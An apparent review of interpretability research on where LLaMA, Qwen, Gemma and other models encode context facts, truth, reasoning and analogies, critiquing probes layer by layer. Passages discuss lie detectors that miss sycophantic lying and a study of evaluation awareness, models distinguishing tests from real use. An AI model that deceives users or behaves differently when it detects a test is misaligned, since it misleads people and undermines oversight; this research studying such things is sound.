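When a prompt states a fact, the model has to carry it from the prompt to the answer. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this in the chat versions of LLaMA 2 in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* For each of 50 well-known facts, ChatGPT wrote 100 passages supporting the truth and 100 supporting a false alternative. For example, one set described Mike Flanagan as a film director and the other as a graphic designer.

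Ju and colleagues gave the model a passage followed by a question, such as "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?" At every layer, they used a linear probe to predict, from the representation of a question token, which kind of passage had come before. They scored the probes by V-usable information, the number of bits about the kind of passage that a linear probe can extract.

At the last token of the question, the score generally rose with depth. It stayed high in the upper layers of the 7B and 13B models, but in the 70B model it rose more slowly and fell near the last layer. In the lower layers, tokens such as "Mike" and "occupation" scored higher than the rest of the question. This advantage shrank with depth and eventually reversed. Ju and colleagues attribute this to attention spreading the information to other tokens.

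A probe could solve this task without the model having linked the occupation to Flanagan, because passages about film and passages about graphic design differ in topic throughout. Another of their experiments is less open to this objection. They made up four random passwords for "the president's laptop" and had ChatGPT write 100 passages for each. The probe had to identify the password, so a perfect score would be 2 bits. These are averages for the last token in the 70B model, with and without five irrelevant passages between the password and the question:

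| Layers | 20–24 | 30–34 | 35–39 | 40–44 | 50–54 | 55–59 | 65–69 | 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant passages | 0.04 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.87 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 0.95 |
| Five irrelevant passages | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.44 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.76 | 1.08 | 0.43 |

Ju and colleagues conclude that LLaMA 2 encodes more of the prompt's knowledge in its upper layers. The table only partly supports this, because without irrelevant passages the score peaks about two thirds of the way up the model and then falls by half.

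They also describe the low scores in the middle layers as gradual forgetting caused by the irrelevant passages. But the model still answered almost every question correctly, and with five irrelevant passages the score jumped from −0.44 to 1.47 within a few layers. (A negative score means that the probe did worse on new passages than a predictor with no access to the hidden states.) A simpler explanation is that the password remained available at the earlier tokens and attention brought it to the last token only around layer 40, in which case the middle layers had no password to forget at that position.

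### True and false statements

A model can also represent whether a complete statement, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to find where LLaMA 2 does this. They prompted the model to label statements as true or false and replaced hidden states from a false statement with those from a true one. In the 13B model, three groups of states affected the label: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the last token of the prompt. The output head could decode "true" from the last group. Here too, the information affects the answer at one token before the output head can decode it at another.

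Marks and Tegmark probed the hidden state over the full stop, at layer 15 of 40 in the 13B model. Their simplest probe uses the difference between the average states of true and false statements as its direction. They preferred this to logistic regression, which may tilt its direction to avoid interference from other features. They then tested the probes on statements with a different topic and structure. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on "larger" and "smaller" comparisons, such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

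A probe might only detect text to which the model assigns a high probability. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. Likelihood doesn't explain the transfer, because these probes did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where true statements tended to be unlikely, as with "The city of Paris is not in Japan".

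They also added the probe directions to the hidden states to make the model treat false Spanish translations as true. On a scale where 1 means the model accepts them as confidently as real translations, the difference between averages scored 0.85 in the 13B model after training on city statements and their negations. Logistic regression scored only 0.33, although it classified the statements about equally well. These results are harder to interpret because the direction for likely text scored 0.70, and true translations are much more likely text than false ones. An intervention could therefore have changed the label through likelihood.

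### Do truth probes generalise?

The word "not" is a severe test, because a probe trained on affirmative statements can learn the wrong property:

| Statement | City and country belong together | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes |

A statement without "not" is true exactly when its city and country belong together, so these statements can't be used to tell whether a probe has learned truth or only that pairing. A probe that has learned only the pairing will get every negated statement wrong.

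Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA 2 13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite for affirmative and negated statements. The two directions were at right angles further up and aligned only in later layers. They suggest that the model first represents close association and then something nearer to truth.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same reversal in probe scores. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4, but the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means the probes ranked almost every false statement above every true one. They transferred well only in the middle layers. Truth therefore becomes readable at layer 4 if the test statements resemble the training data, but only at some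 point after layer 10 if they include negations.

Other recent work supports a fairly general truth direction, within limits. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalised well to logical variations of their training statements and to question answering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested five kinds of truth, including ethical and fictional truth, and several kinds of dishonesty. Its linear probes transferred between most of these domains but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and on a category called expectation-inverted lying.

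Training a probe on all domains together restored good performance, so one direction can work for every domain in the study. A probe trained on a single domain may not find that direction, and a probe trained on all of them may still fail on a kind of lie that was missing from its training data. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, moved sycophantic lying further from the other domains. A lie detector trained on plain factual statements could therefore miss sycophantic lies, one of the more common ways a chat assistant misleads people.

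*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why a model trained to predict words would separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so keeping track of truth helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer transformer, trained on artificial data with this pattern, memorised individual facts within a few steps and learned to separate true from false much later. If large models learn in the same way, recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle doesn't require a truth direction, and a model could recall the fact well before a truth probe works on it.

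## At which layers can reasoning be read?

A model needs only one fact to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", but to decide whether a llama could give birth twice during a war that lasted from 1945 to 1946, it must compare the length of a llama's pregnancy with the length of the war. Chen and colleagues concluded from option scores that LLaMA 2 has some ability to reason in every layer, although its ReClor scores were below chance in the earliest layers. Jin and colleagues trained probes instead and found the answers to questions like the llama one easiest to read in the middle layers.

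Their "Concept Depth" hypothesis is that simple concepts become readable in shallow layers and complex ones only in deeper layers. They tested it with nine yes-or-no datasets on nine Gemma, LLaMA 2 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Three datasets concern facts, four concern sentiment, sarcasm or hate speech, and two, StrategyQA and Coinflip, concern reasoning. StrategyQA, the source of the llama question, has 2,290 questions that require unstated intermediate steps. Coinflip has 500 short texts in which a coin starts heads up and several people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. The model must say whether the coin is still heads up.

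These are the probe accuracies for five of the datasets in the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B:

| Dataset | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (true or false locations) | 48.1 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| CommonClaim (common knowledge) | 74.1 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| Counterfact (true or false facts) | 48.6 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
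| StrategyQA | 56.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 69.3 |
| Coinflip | 47.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 70.0 | 64.5 |

Probe accuracy on Cities is almost perfect a quarter of the way through the layers. Accuracy on the two reasoning datasets, StrategyQA and Coinflip, peaks around the middle and then declines. Gemma-7B shows the same pattern with a later peak. Its accuracy reaches 73.3% on StrategyQA and 88.0% on Coinflip two thirds of the way through, then falls to 60.4% and 57.0%. Jin and colleagues treat 70% as the threshold for understanding a task, and accuracy on StrategyQA does not reliably stay above it.

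Scores on Counterfact, which tests single facts, also peak in the middle layers, so the peak is not specific to reasoning. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations* (2026) found the same rise, middle peak and late decline for probes that predict how concrete or abstract a word is. The shape may have more to do with how decoders use their last layers, which prepare the next word. The StrategyQA prompts end with a request to think step by step, so the next word begins an explanation rather than the answer. This can't fully explain the late decline, because the Coinflip prompts ask for the answer directly and their scores fall even further.

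On CommonClaim, the first-layer probe is right 74% of the time because the labels are unbalanced. Its F1 score is only 0.034, so it gave nearly every statement the more common label. By the middle of the model, F1 has risen to 0.515, while accuracy has gained less than two points. Accuracy alone makes CommonClaim appear readable from the first layer, and Jin and colleagues describe it as a task that the models understand early.

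### Jumping and converging points

To compare curves, Jin and colleagues divide each layer's accuracy by that of the layer before:

β(i) = accuracy(i) / accuracy(i−1)

The jumping point is the first layer at which this ratio reaches 1.1. The converging point should mark where the curve levels off, but as printed it is the last layer at which β(i) differs from 1 by less than 0.03. Jin and colleagues state both as relative depths.

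Suppose a ten-layer model gives these accuracies (invented numbers):

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 | 51 | 58 | 72 | 86 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| β | – | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The jumping point is layer 2, or 0.2. Most people would say that the curve levels off at layer 6, but the printed formula gives layer 9 because it selects the last flat layer, which is the final layer for any curve that ends flat. Selecting the first flat layer instead would give layer 1, where the probe's accuracy is still at chance.

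The converging points that Jin and colleagues report evidently follow a rule other than their printed formula. They report early converging points for tasks on which accuracy hardly changes, but the formula would put those points at the end of the model. Their claim that larger models converge earlier is hard to assess without knowing which rule they used.

The jumping point also depends on how many layers a model has. If accuracy rises from 50% to 75% over four layers, growing by the same ratio at each, that ratio is 1.107 and the first of these layers is the jumping point. If the same rise takes eight layers, the ratio is 1.052 and there is no jumping point.

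Even irrelevant text can change the layers at which information becomes readable. When Jin and colleagues put a meaningless string such as "aaa" in front of movie reviews and headlines, probe accuracy for Gemma-2B rose at deeper layers than it did without the string. Storing the model's weights with 8 bits instead of 32 had a similar effect.

### Are the complex tasks really more complex?

Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes succeed on it in the first or middle layers, and complex if they succeed only in deeper layers or not at all. The finding that complex tasks need deeper layers is therefore true by definition.

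They defend the grading with a separate measure of difficulty. They asked three chat models, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and QWen2-7B-Instruct, to answer every example, and ranked the datasets by average accuracy. They report a significant correlation with the probe results. However, the two gradings differ on the datasets that matter, so the separate measure does not remove the circularity.

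| Dataset | Average accuracy when prompted | Category from probing |
|---|---|---|
| Coinflip | 59.2 | Complex |
| CommonClaim | 64.9 | Easy |
| Sarcasm | 66.0 | Easy |
| StrategyQA | 69.7 | Complex |
| Counterfact | 71.3 | Complex |
| HateEval | 76.4 | Easy |
| STSA (movie reviews) | 91.2 | Easy |
| Cities | 92.0 | Easy |
| IMDb (movie reviews) | 93.8 | Easy |

Of the three datasets that were hardest for prompted models, only Coinflip is also among the three classed as complex from the probe results. Sarcasm was harder for the chat models than StrategyQA, yet probes on LLaMA 2 13B detected it with 93.6% accuracy halfway through the layers. The data support the claim that probe accuracy curves differ in depth and height between datasets, but they don't show that these differences result from how much reasoning a dataset requires.

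### What a yes-or-no answer can show

A probe trained on StrategyQA learns to predict "yes" or "no" from the hidden state at the end of the question. The probe can do better than guessing even if the model does no reasoning. Questions that combine seemingly unrelated topics, such as llamas and a war in Vietnam, may have the answer "no" more often, and the probe could then succeed just by detecting how unusual the combination is. The truth probes had the same problem with pairs of cities and countries.

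A linear probe can reach 69% accuracy on Coinflip even if the model represents each person's flip separately and has not combined them. This assumes four people, as in both examples that Jin and colleagues print, who each flip the coin half the time. Zero, one, two, three and four flips then occur in 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 of 16 equally likely sequences, and the coin is still heads up after an even number. A probe that answers "yes" for up to two flips and "no" for more is right in 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 of the 16 cases. No weighted sum of the four separate flips can do better, so a linear probe that scores well above 69% must be using information that the model has already combined.

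Gemma-7B's first layer scores 69.0%, which is what this shortcut would score, although with so few examples each score could be off by several points. The peaks of 82.5% in LLaMA 2 13B and 88.0% in Gemma-7B are too high for the shortcut to explain. Coinflip is therefore better evidence than StrategyQA that the middle layers contain a computed result, even though both datasets have yes-or-no labels.

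A more informative label would be an intermediate result that is neither stated in the question nor determined by the final answer. In Coinflip, this could be the side of the coin showing after the second person's turn. If only the first and third people flip it, the coin shows tails at that point and heads at the end. If nobody flips it, it shows heads throughout. The answer is "yes" both times, so a probe that distinguished the two cases would have to use more than the answer. Patching the intermediate result would then test whether the model relies on it.

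### Facts in two hops

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for an intermediate result of this kind in LLaMA 2. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but does not appear in the prompt. The dataset has 45,595 such prompts covering 52 combinations of relations.

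To test for the first hop, they applied the output head to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name, in this case "Stevie". They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Stevie Wonder, either by replacing the song with "Thriller" or by replacing "the singer" with "a plagiarist". They counted a higher log probability for the original description as evidence of the first hop. By chance, the original would score higher 50% of the time.

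The second replacement, which changes only the relation, is the stricter test because it keeps the song in the prompt. "Superstition" and "Stevie Wonder" often occur together, so naming the song may be enough to raise the score.

For the second hop, they compared the model's final prediction with its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two sets of word probabilities, the score is

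consistency = ½ Σ p₁ log p₂ + ½ Σ p₂ log p₁

and it is higher when the predictions are more alike. This works even if the model is wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is. They moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increases the score for "Stevie", let the remaining layers run, and checked whether consistency rose. Chance is again 50%.

| Share of prompts at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
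|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

In the 7B model, the first row peaks at layer 31, which is the last layer if the count starts at 0. The readout there is the probability that "Stevie" comes next in the text. The stricter comparison peaks at layer 20, which is a better estimate of where the model has resolved the description. The second hop has its strongest effect at layer 30.

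Both hops succeeded together for at most 46% of the prompts in the 7B model. Chance is 25%, but if the two hops were unrelated, their peak success rates would already give about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45%. This calculation is rough because the peaks are not all at the same layer, but it suggests that a model that identifies the singer is not especially likely to use that result. Success also varied widely between types of prompt. For prompts about the president of a country with a given national anthem, the first hop succeeded up to 100% of the time and the second up to 89%.

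Yang and colleagues say their figures may be a lower bound, because they changed one layer at a time and tested only one route to the answer. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Biran and colleagues (2024) and Yu and colleagues (2025) found that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved. One reason could be that the bridge entity emerges too late. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add the attributes of a named subject. If "Stevie Wonder" emerges only at layer 20, those MLPs have already run, and the model can't send the same token through them again.

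The hops also don't have to become readable in logical order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that at the last token of the prompt, entities from later hops are often easier to decode than those from earlier hops, even in shallow layers. "Lula" could therefore become readable there before "Stevie Wonder". The paper distinguishes recall across layers, which it finds at the subject, from recall across tokens, where the accumulated context brings up an answer without first making each bridge entity explicit. A probe for the bridge entity at the last token could fail even though the model had retrieved that entity at an earlier token.

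### Analogies

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probing with prompting on a different kind of reasoning. It tests LLaMA 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on two tasks. In the narrative task, two short stories match if they illustrate the same proverb, even when their characters and settings differ. In the rhetorical task, the matches are phrases that mirror each other in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded" (in translation).

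The probe or the prompted model had to rank a list of candidates by how well they matched a given text. The score is mean average precision, calculated by finding, for each true match, the share of true matches among the candidates ranked at or above it, and averaging these shares. If the two true matches rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Narrative | Rhetorical |
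|---|---|---|
| Best probe, all layers | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Distance between the phrases, no model | – | 0.98 |
| LLaMA 3, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90–0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 as knowledge that LLaMA 3 has but can't express when prompted. The distance baseline makes this doubtful. Mirrored phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, so a rule based only on distance outperforms every probe. The hidden states came from a pass over the whole sermon and could contain information about which phrases were neighbours. The prompts listed the candidates in random order so that position would not indicate the match. The probe may therefore have had a cue that the prompted model lacked. A fair comparison would use non-matching phrases that are as close together as the true matches.

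The rhetorical score rises from about 0.74 in the first three layers to a peak of about 0.94 at layers 8 and 9, and then stays above 0.90. These layer results appear to come from the 1B model. Position alone can produce this score, so the peak doesn't show at which layers analogical reasoning can be read.

The narrative probes score between 0.33 and 0.35 at every layer, so they have no meaningful peak. When prompted, the 1B and 8B models ranked a matching story above a non-matching one only 49% and 45% of the time, which is no better than a random order and corresponds to a precision of 0.35. If the probes ranked lists with a similar share of matches, their scores are also close to chance.

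### Trees

Reasoning often has the form of a tree, with a problem divided into parts and each part into smaller ones. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states reflect this structure. They gave Qwen-based models a drawing of a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, and sometimes on to a third. The probes read the hidden states at the node numbers in the model's final answer.

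One probe predicts a node's depth below the root. The other predicts the distance between two nodes, which is the number of branches one has to cross. For hidden states x₁ and x₂, it learns a matrix B such that

‖B(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≈ distance in the tree

Before training their probes, Dawes and colleagues reduced each hidden state to its ten main directions of variation to limit overfitting. In the 14B Qwen model trained to write out its reasoning, both probes worked best in roughly layers 25 to 35. They were also more accurate when the model had found the right path.

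A simpler explanation for the distance result, however, is that the hidden states record only each number's place in the written answer. On a shortest path through a tree, two nodes three places apart in the answer are also three branches apart in the tree, so the probe could recover distance from position alone. This would also explain why the probe works less well on wrong answers, where neighbouring numbers need not be neighbours in the tree.

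Paths with two stages can help show whether a probe reads distance in the tree or only position in the answer. If the model goes from node A through its parent P to A's sibling B, then back through P to the root R, the answer lists A, P, B, P and R. A and R are then four places apart in the answer but two branches apart in the tree. Accurate predictions of tree distance for such pairs would be evidence that the model represents the tree. The published baseline shuffles the nodes, which doesn't control for position.

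This objection applies less to depth, because depth falls and then rises again along many paths. But when Dawes and colleagues applied the probes to larger trees, the probes still predicted distance well, while their depth predictions correlated with the true values at only 0.2 to 0.3.

The results were weaker for GSM8K word problems. Another language model labeled which steps of a written solution depended on which others, and the probes had to predict the resulting structure from each step's hidden states.

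| Best correlation on GSM8K | Distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 14B reasoning model | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 14B chat model | 0.26 | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation, and one of 0.49 for about 24%. Errors by the judge would lower these figures, so the hidden states may contain more structure than the probes detected. The figures could also be too high, because later steps in a solution tend to depend on more earlier steps, and a probe for a step's position would therefore partly predict its depth.

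Dawes and colleagues also removed the directions that the probes used. On the tree task, this lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six main directions of variation in the model's written reasoning. On GSM8K, it lowered the chat model's accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for random directions, which is strong evidence that the model depends on something in these directions. The reasoning model lost only 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for random directions, a difference of at most 11 problems in a set of no more than 400.

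### Predicting whether the answer is right

A probe can also predict whether the model's answer is correct, rather than what the answer is. The tree probes fit better on correct paths, which suggests that hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, although Dawes and colleagues trained their probes on tree structure and not on correctness.

A correctness probe could succeed simply by detecting hard questions. A model is more likely to fail a seven-step word problem than a two-step one, and a probe can pick up this difference from the question alone. A better test is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether the probe can identify the correct ones. The difficulty is then the same for every answer, so the probe has to use something that differs between them. Success would still show only that right and wrong answers are distinguishable at some layer, which could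 happen because the wrong ones are worded more hesitantly.

### When the model writes out its steps

The tree probes read the final path, which the reasoning models wrote only after a chain of thought. The model may have worked out the path hundreds of tokens earlier. The tree is easiest to read at layers 25 to 35 while the model writes its answer, but the model could have originally computed the path at other layers.

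A chain of thought lets a model use its layers more than once. The juice-box problem in the LLaMA 2 study, for example, has the answer 3 × 5 × 25 = 375. If a 32-layer model answers immediately, it has to fit every step into those 32 layers. If it first writes "3 × 5 = 15", the "15" enters the next pass as text at layer 0, and the model has another 32 layers in which to multiply it by 25. Each further written step adds another pass.

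The same number can then be readable at very different depths. Just before the model writes "15", a probe might find the number only from layer 20 on. Once "15" is written, a probe at that token can read it from the embedding, however hard the multiplication was. Similarly, a yes-or-no probe at the end of a chain that concludes "so the answer is yes" would work at the first layer.

Jin and colleagues avoided this by reading the hidden state before the model had written anything, even when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Their StrategyQA curve therefore shows how much of the answer is available before the model writes out any reasoning. It can't show where a model that does write out its reasoning would reach the answer.

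Locating a step in a chain requires reporting both the token and the layer. If a probe can already read 375 at the end of the juice-box question, the model had the result before it wrote any steps, and the chain may only present it. If 375 becomes readable only after "15 × 25 =", the written step probably contributed to it. Deleting or changing the "15" and letting the model continue would test this directly.

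Some experimental models feed a hidden state back into the model instead of a written word, a method called continuous chain of thought. *Linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning*, a forum post, considers how such a model might search a network of connected nodes. Under its hypothesis, the state after t steps is the sum of the vectors for all nodes that can be reached in t moves:

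h(t) = Σ u(v), summed over nodes v reachable in t moves

If this is right, a node three moves away appears at the third step of the chain, and probing the first step would not find it at any layer.

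## Do the informative layers shift as models grow?

If a probe scores highest at layer 14 of a 28-layer model, the peak in an 80-layer model of the same family might be at layer 40, the same relative depth of 0.5. It might instead stay near layer 14, a relative depth of 0.18, if working out the property takes a fixed number of steps and the larger model just has more layers after them. Or the peak might move differently for each property and model family, in which case size alone would not predict its position.

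The evidence so far is mixed. The "stretching effect" in the two sizes of BERT supports the idea that informative layers stay at the same relative depth as models grow. Jin and colleagues instead reported that larger models converge earlier, but they did not clearly explain the rule they used to determine convergence. The three LLaMA 2 models had similar curves in their lower layers, though part of that similarity came from a copying error.

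Probe accuracy can rise with model size without the best layer changing. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and dates became more accurate with model size at a fixed 60% of the depth, which doesn't show whether the best layer moved.

### Middle layers against the last layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models to find which gives the best embedding of a whole text. They used 32 standard tasks, such as classifying texts, clustering them and judging their similarity. The models included BERT, the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text without attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

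This comparison favours the intermediate layers because it compares the best of many with only the last layer. Even if all layers were equally good, the best intermediate one would usually score higher by chance. Chance could hardly produce a 16% improvement, but it might account for part of a 2% one.

Skean and colleagues explain the advantage by compression. They measure how widely the token vectors of a text spread out:

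S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along their i-th main direction. If all the vectors point the same way, S is 0. If they spread evenly over eight directions, S is log 8, or about 2.08. In Pythia, S drops in the middle layers, while in BERT it stays fairly level. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of decoders discard noise and keep what matters. But BERT's middle layers also beat its last layer without a comparable drop in S, so compression can't fully explain why middle layers do better.

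As Pythia grows from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, its middle layers compress more strongly, but the location of the compression does not change.

The term "intermediate" is also too broad to show whether peaks move. In the conference slides *Layer by Layer Uncovering Hidden Representations in Language Models*, Skean (2025) recommends testing layers at 20 to 70% of the depth. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of research comparing language models with the brain, describes multilingual models in which the correlation between languages grew until about three quarters of the depth. A peak could move from 70% to 20% of the depth as models grow and still count as intermediate.

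### Evidence for a stable depth

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest support for the idea that the most informative layers stay at about the same relative depth as models grow. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, they tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, three each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They trained linear probes on each model's representations, averaged over a text's tokens, for 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. The best depth was around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and it varied little with size within each family.

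Odonnat and colleagues read eight points within each layer, so these depths don't refer to the usual hidden state. The best point for eight of the nine models was the output of the second normalisation step, just before the MLP. At 60% of the depth, this output scored 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points higher than the hidden state after the last layer. The ordinary residual stream at the same depth scored only half a percentage point higher on average, and 1.1 points lower in the smallest Llama model.

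Averaging over tokens may be one reason. A few tokens with very large vectors can dominate the average unless normalisation makes the tokens contribute more equally. Whatever the cause, probing only the residual stream of the same models would have given much less reason to prefer the middle layers.

An average over 24 tasks can also hide shifts in individual tasks. If topics became readable at earlier layers in larger models and sentiment at later ones, the two changes could cancel out. In image models, Odonnat and colleagues found that the best depth for a probe trained on clean photographs moved towards earlier layers as the test photographs became more corrupted.

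Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found little shift with model size for a different property, personality traits. They used the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, each measuring one of five traits, such as extraversion. A linear probe predicted the trait from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In every model, accuracy rose steeply to a high level by a relative depth of about 0.2 and changed little in later layers. The curves looked similar for smaller and larger versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, all between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

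Every prompt ended with the same list of traits, so the early rise can't come from the last token's embedding. But Harada and Hamada had only 60 statements, and they tested each with a probe trained on the other 59. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5.2 points, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between model sizes.

Because the accuracy curve is flat, the location of the most informative layers depends on the criterion. The plateau begins at a relative depth of about 0.2, but accuracy in Llama-3-8B was highest at layer 16 of 32, a relative depth of 0.5.

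### Evidence for a shift towards earlier layers

The largest shift is in evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's hidden states differ between tests and real use. Manek (2026) probed 11 models for it in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The probe's direction was the difference between the average hidden states for prompts labelled as tests and those labelled as deployment, across 203 pairs of artificial prompts. Manek then applied this direction to 200 test items and 200 deployment items from another dataset.

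The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen item from one group ranks above a randomly chosen item from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how often the model gave the right answer when asked directly.

| Model | Depth of peak | AUROC at peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.330 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.960 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
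| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.970 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.560 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.021 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.031 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.885 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.976 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.304 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.375 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.430 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

As Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models grow, the most informative layer moves from near the end of the network to much earlier, although the smallest Qwen model doesn't fit the trend. Llama 3.2 shows no such shift, but its two models are close in size. Manek suggests that smaller models may detect tests from surface cues that become linearly separable only in late layers, while larger models may represent the context more abstractly and in earlier layers.

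The early peaks suggest the opposite. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is its first layer. Manek read the hidden state at the input to each layer, before attention. If the layer numbers follow the paper's description, the best result for this model comes from the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. A text's average score at that point can't depend on word order.

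The direction can't contain much about testing in the embeddings either. Manek calculated it at the answer token, such as A or B, that followed each training prompt. That token's embedding depends only on which letter it is, so the difference between the averages can reflect only the letters. Such a direction can still reach an AUROC of 0.754 if the test and deployment items differ in vocabulary or format. A classifier that only counts words would show how much of the score those differences can explain.

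The peak can also move a long way without a large change in the model. Suppose a small model scores 0.74 at the embeddings and 0.79 near the top, and a larger one scores 0.75 and 0.73. The peak moves from near the top to the embeddings, although neither score changes by more than 0.06. Manek's table gives only the highest score for each model, so readers can't tell a jump like this from a gradual shift.

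The shift in Gemma 2 depends heavily on the 27B model, whose best AUROC is 0.586. With 200 items in each group, the standard error is about 0.03. The score is probably above chance, but it is the highest from 46 layers, and many other layers could be almost as good, so the peak's location is weak evidence of a shift.

Models whose probes peak early are also not reliably better at recognising tests when asked directly. The larger Qwen models peaked early and recognised tests more often than the 1.5B and 3B models, but in Gemma 2 the smallest model did best and its probe peaked late.

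### Two peaks in one model

A property may not have a single location that could shift. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, compared the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B with the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on very short texts. Classifiers predicted whether a single object, as in "An apple", was edible or had some other feature, whether two objects were related, and whether an analogy was valid. One valid analogy compared a seed and a tree to an egg and a chicken. The harder invalid analogies swapped the last two objects, so both pairs were still related and the mistake could be detected only by comparing them.

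| Model | Property | Peak layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Features of one object | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 |
| 3B | Relations between two objects | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| 3B | Analogies | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |
| 70B | Relations and analogies, first peak | 12–16 | 0.15–0.20 |
| 70B | Relations and analogies, second peak | 25–33 | 0.31–0.41 |

The 70B model's first peak is close in absolute layer number to the small model's peaks, which is consistent with a fixed number of steps. Its second peak is at nearly the same relative depth as the small model's peak for relations, which is consistent with stretching. A study that reported only the best layer could therefore support either account, depending on which peak was slightly higher.

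The double peak was clearest in what the attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream. It also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model with a different design. Larger models therefore do not always have two peaks.

Bogdan had only 60 word pairs and 50 analogies, so a single curve with two peaks would be weak evidence. The pattern is more credible because it recurred in all four experiments on relations and analogies. Its cause is unknown, but Bogdan speculates that the large model may process short phrases first and wider context later, or that it uses the context to update what it computed at the first peak.

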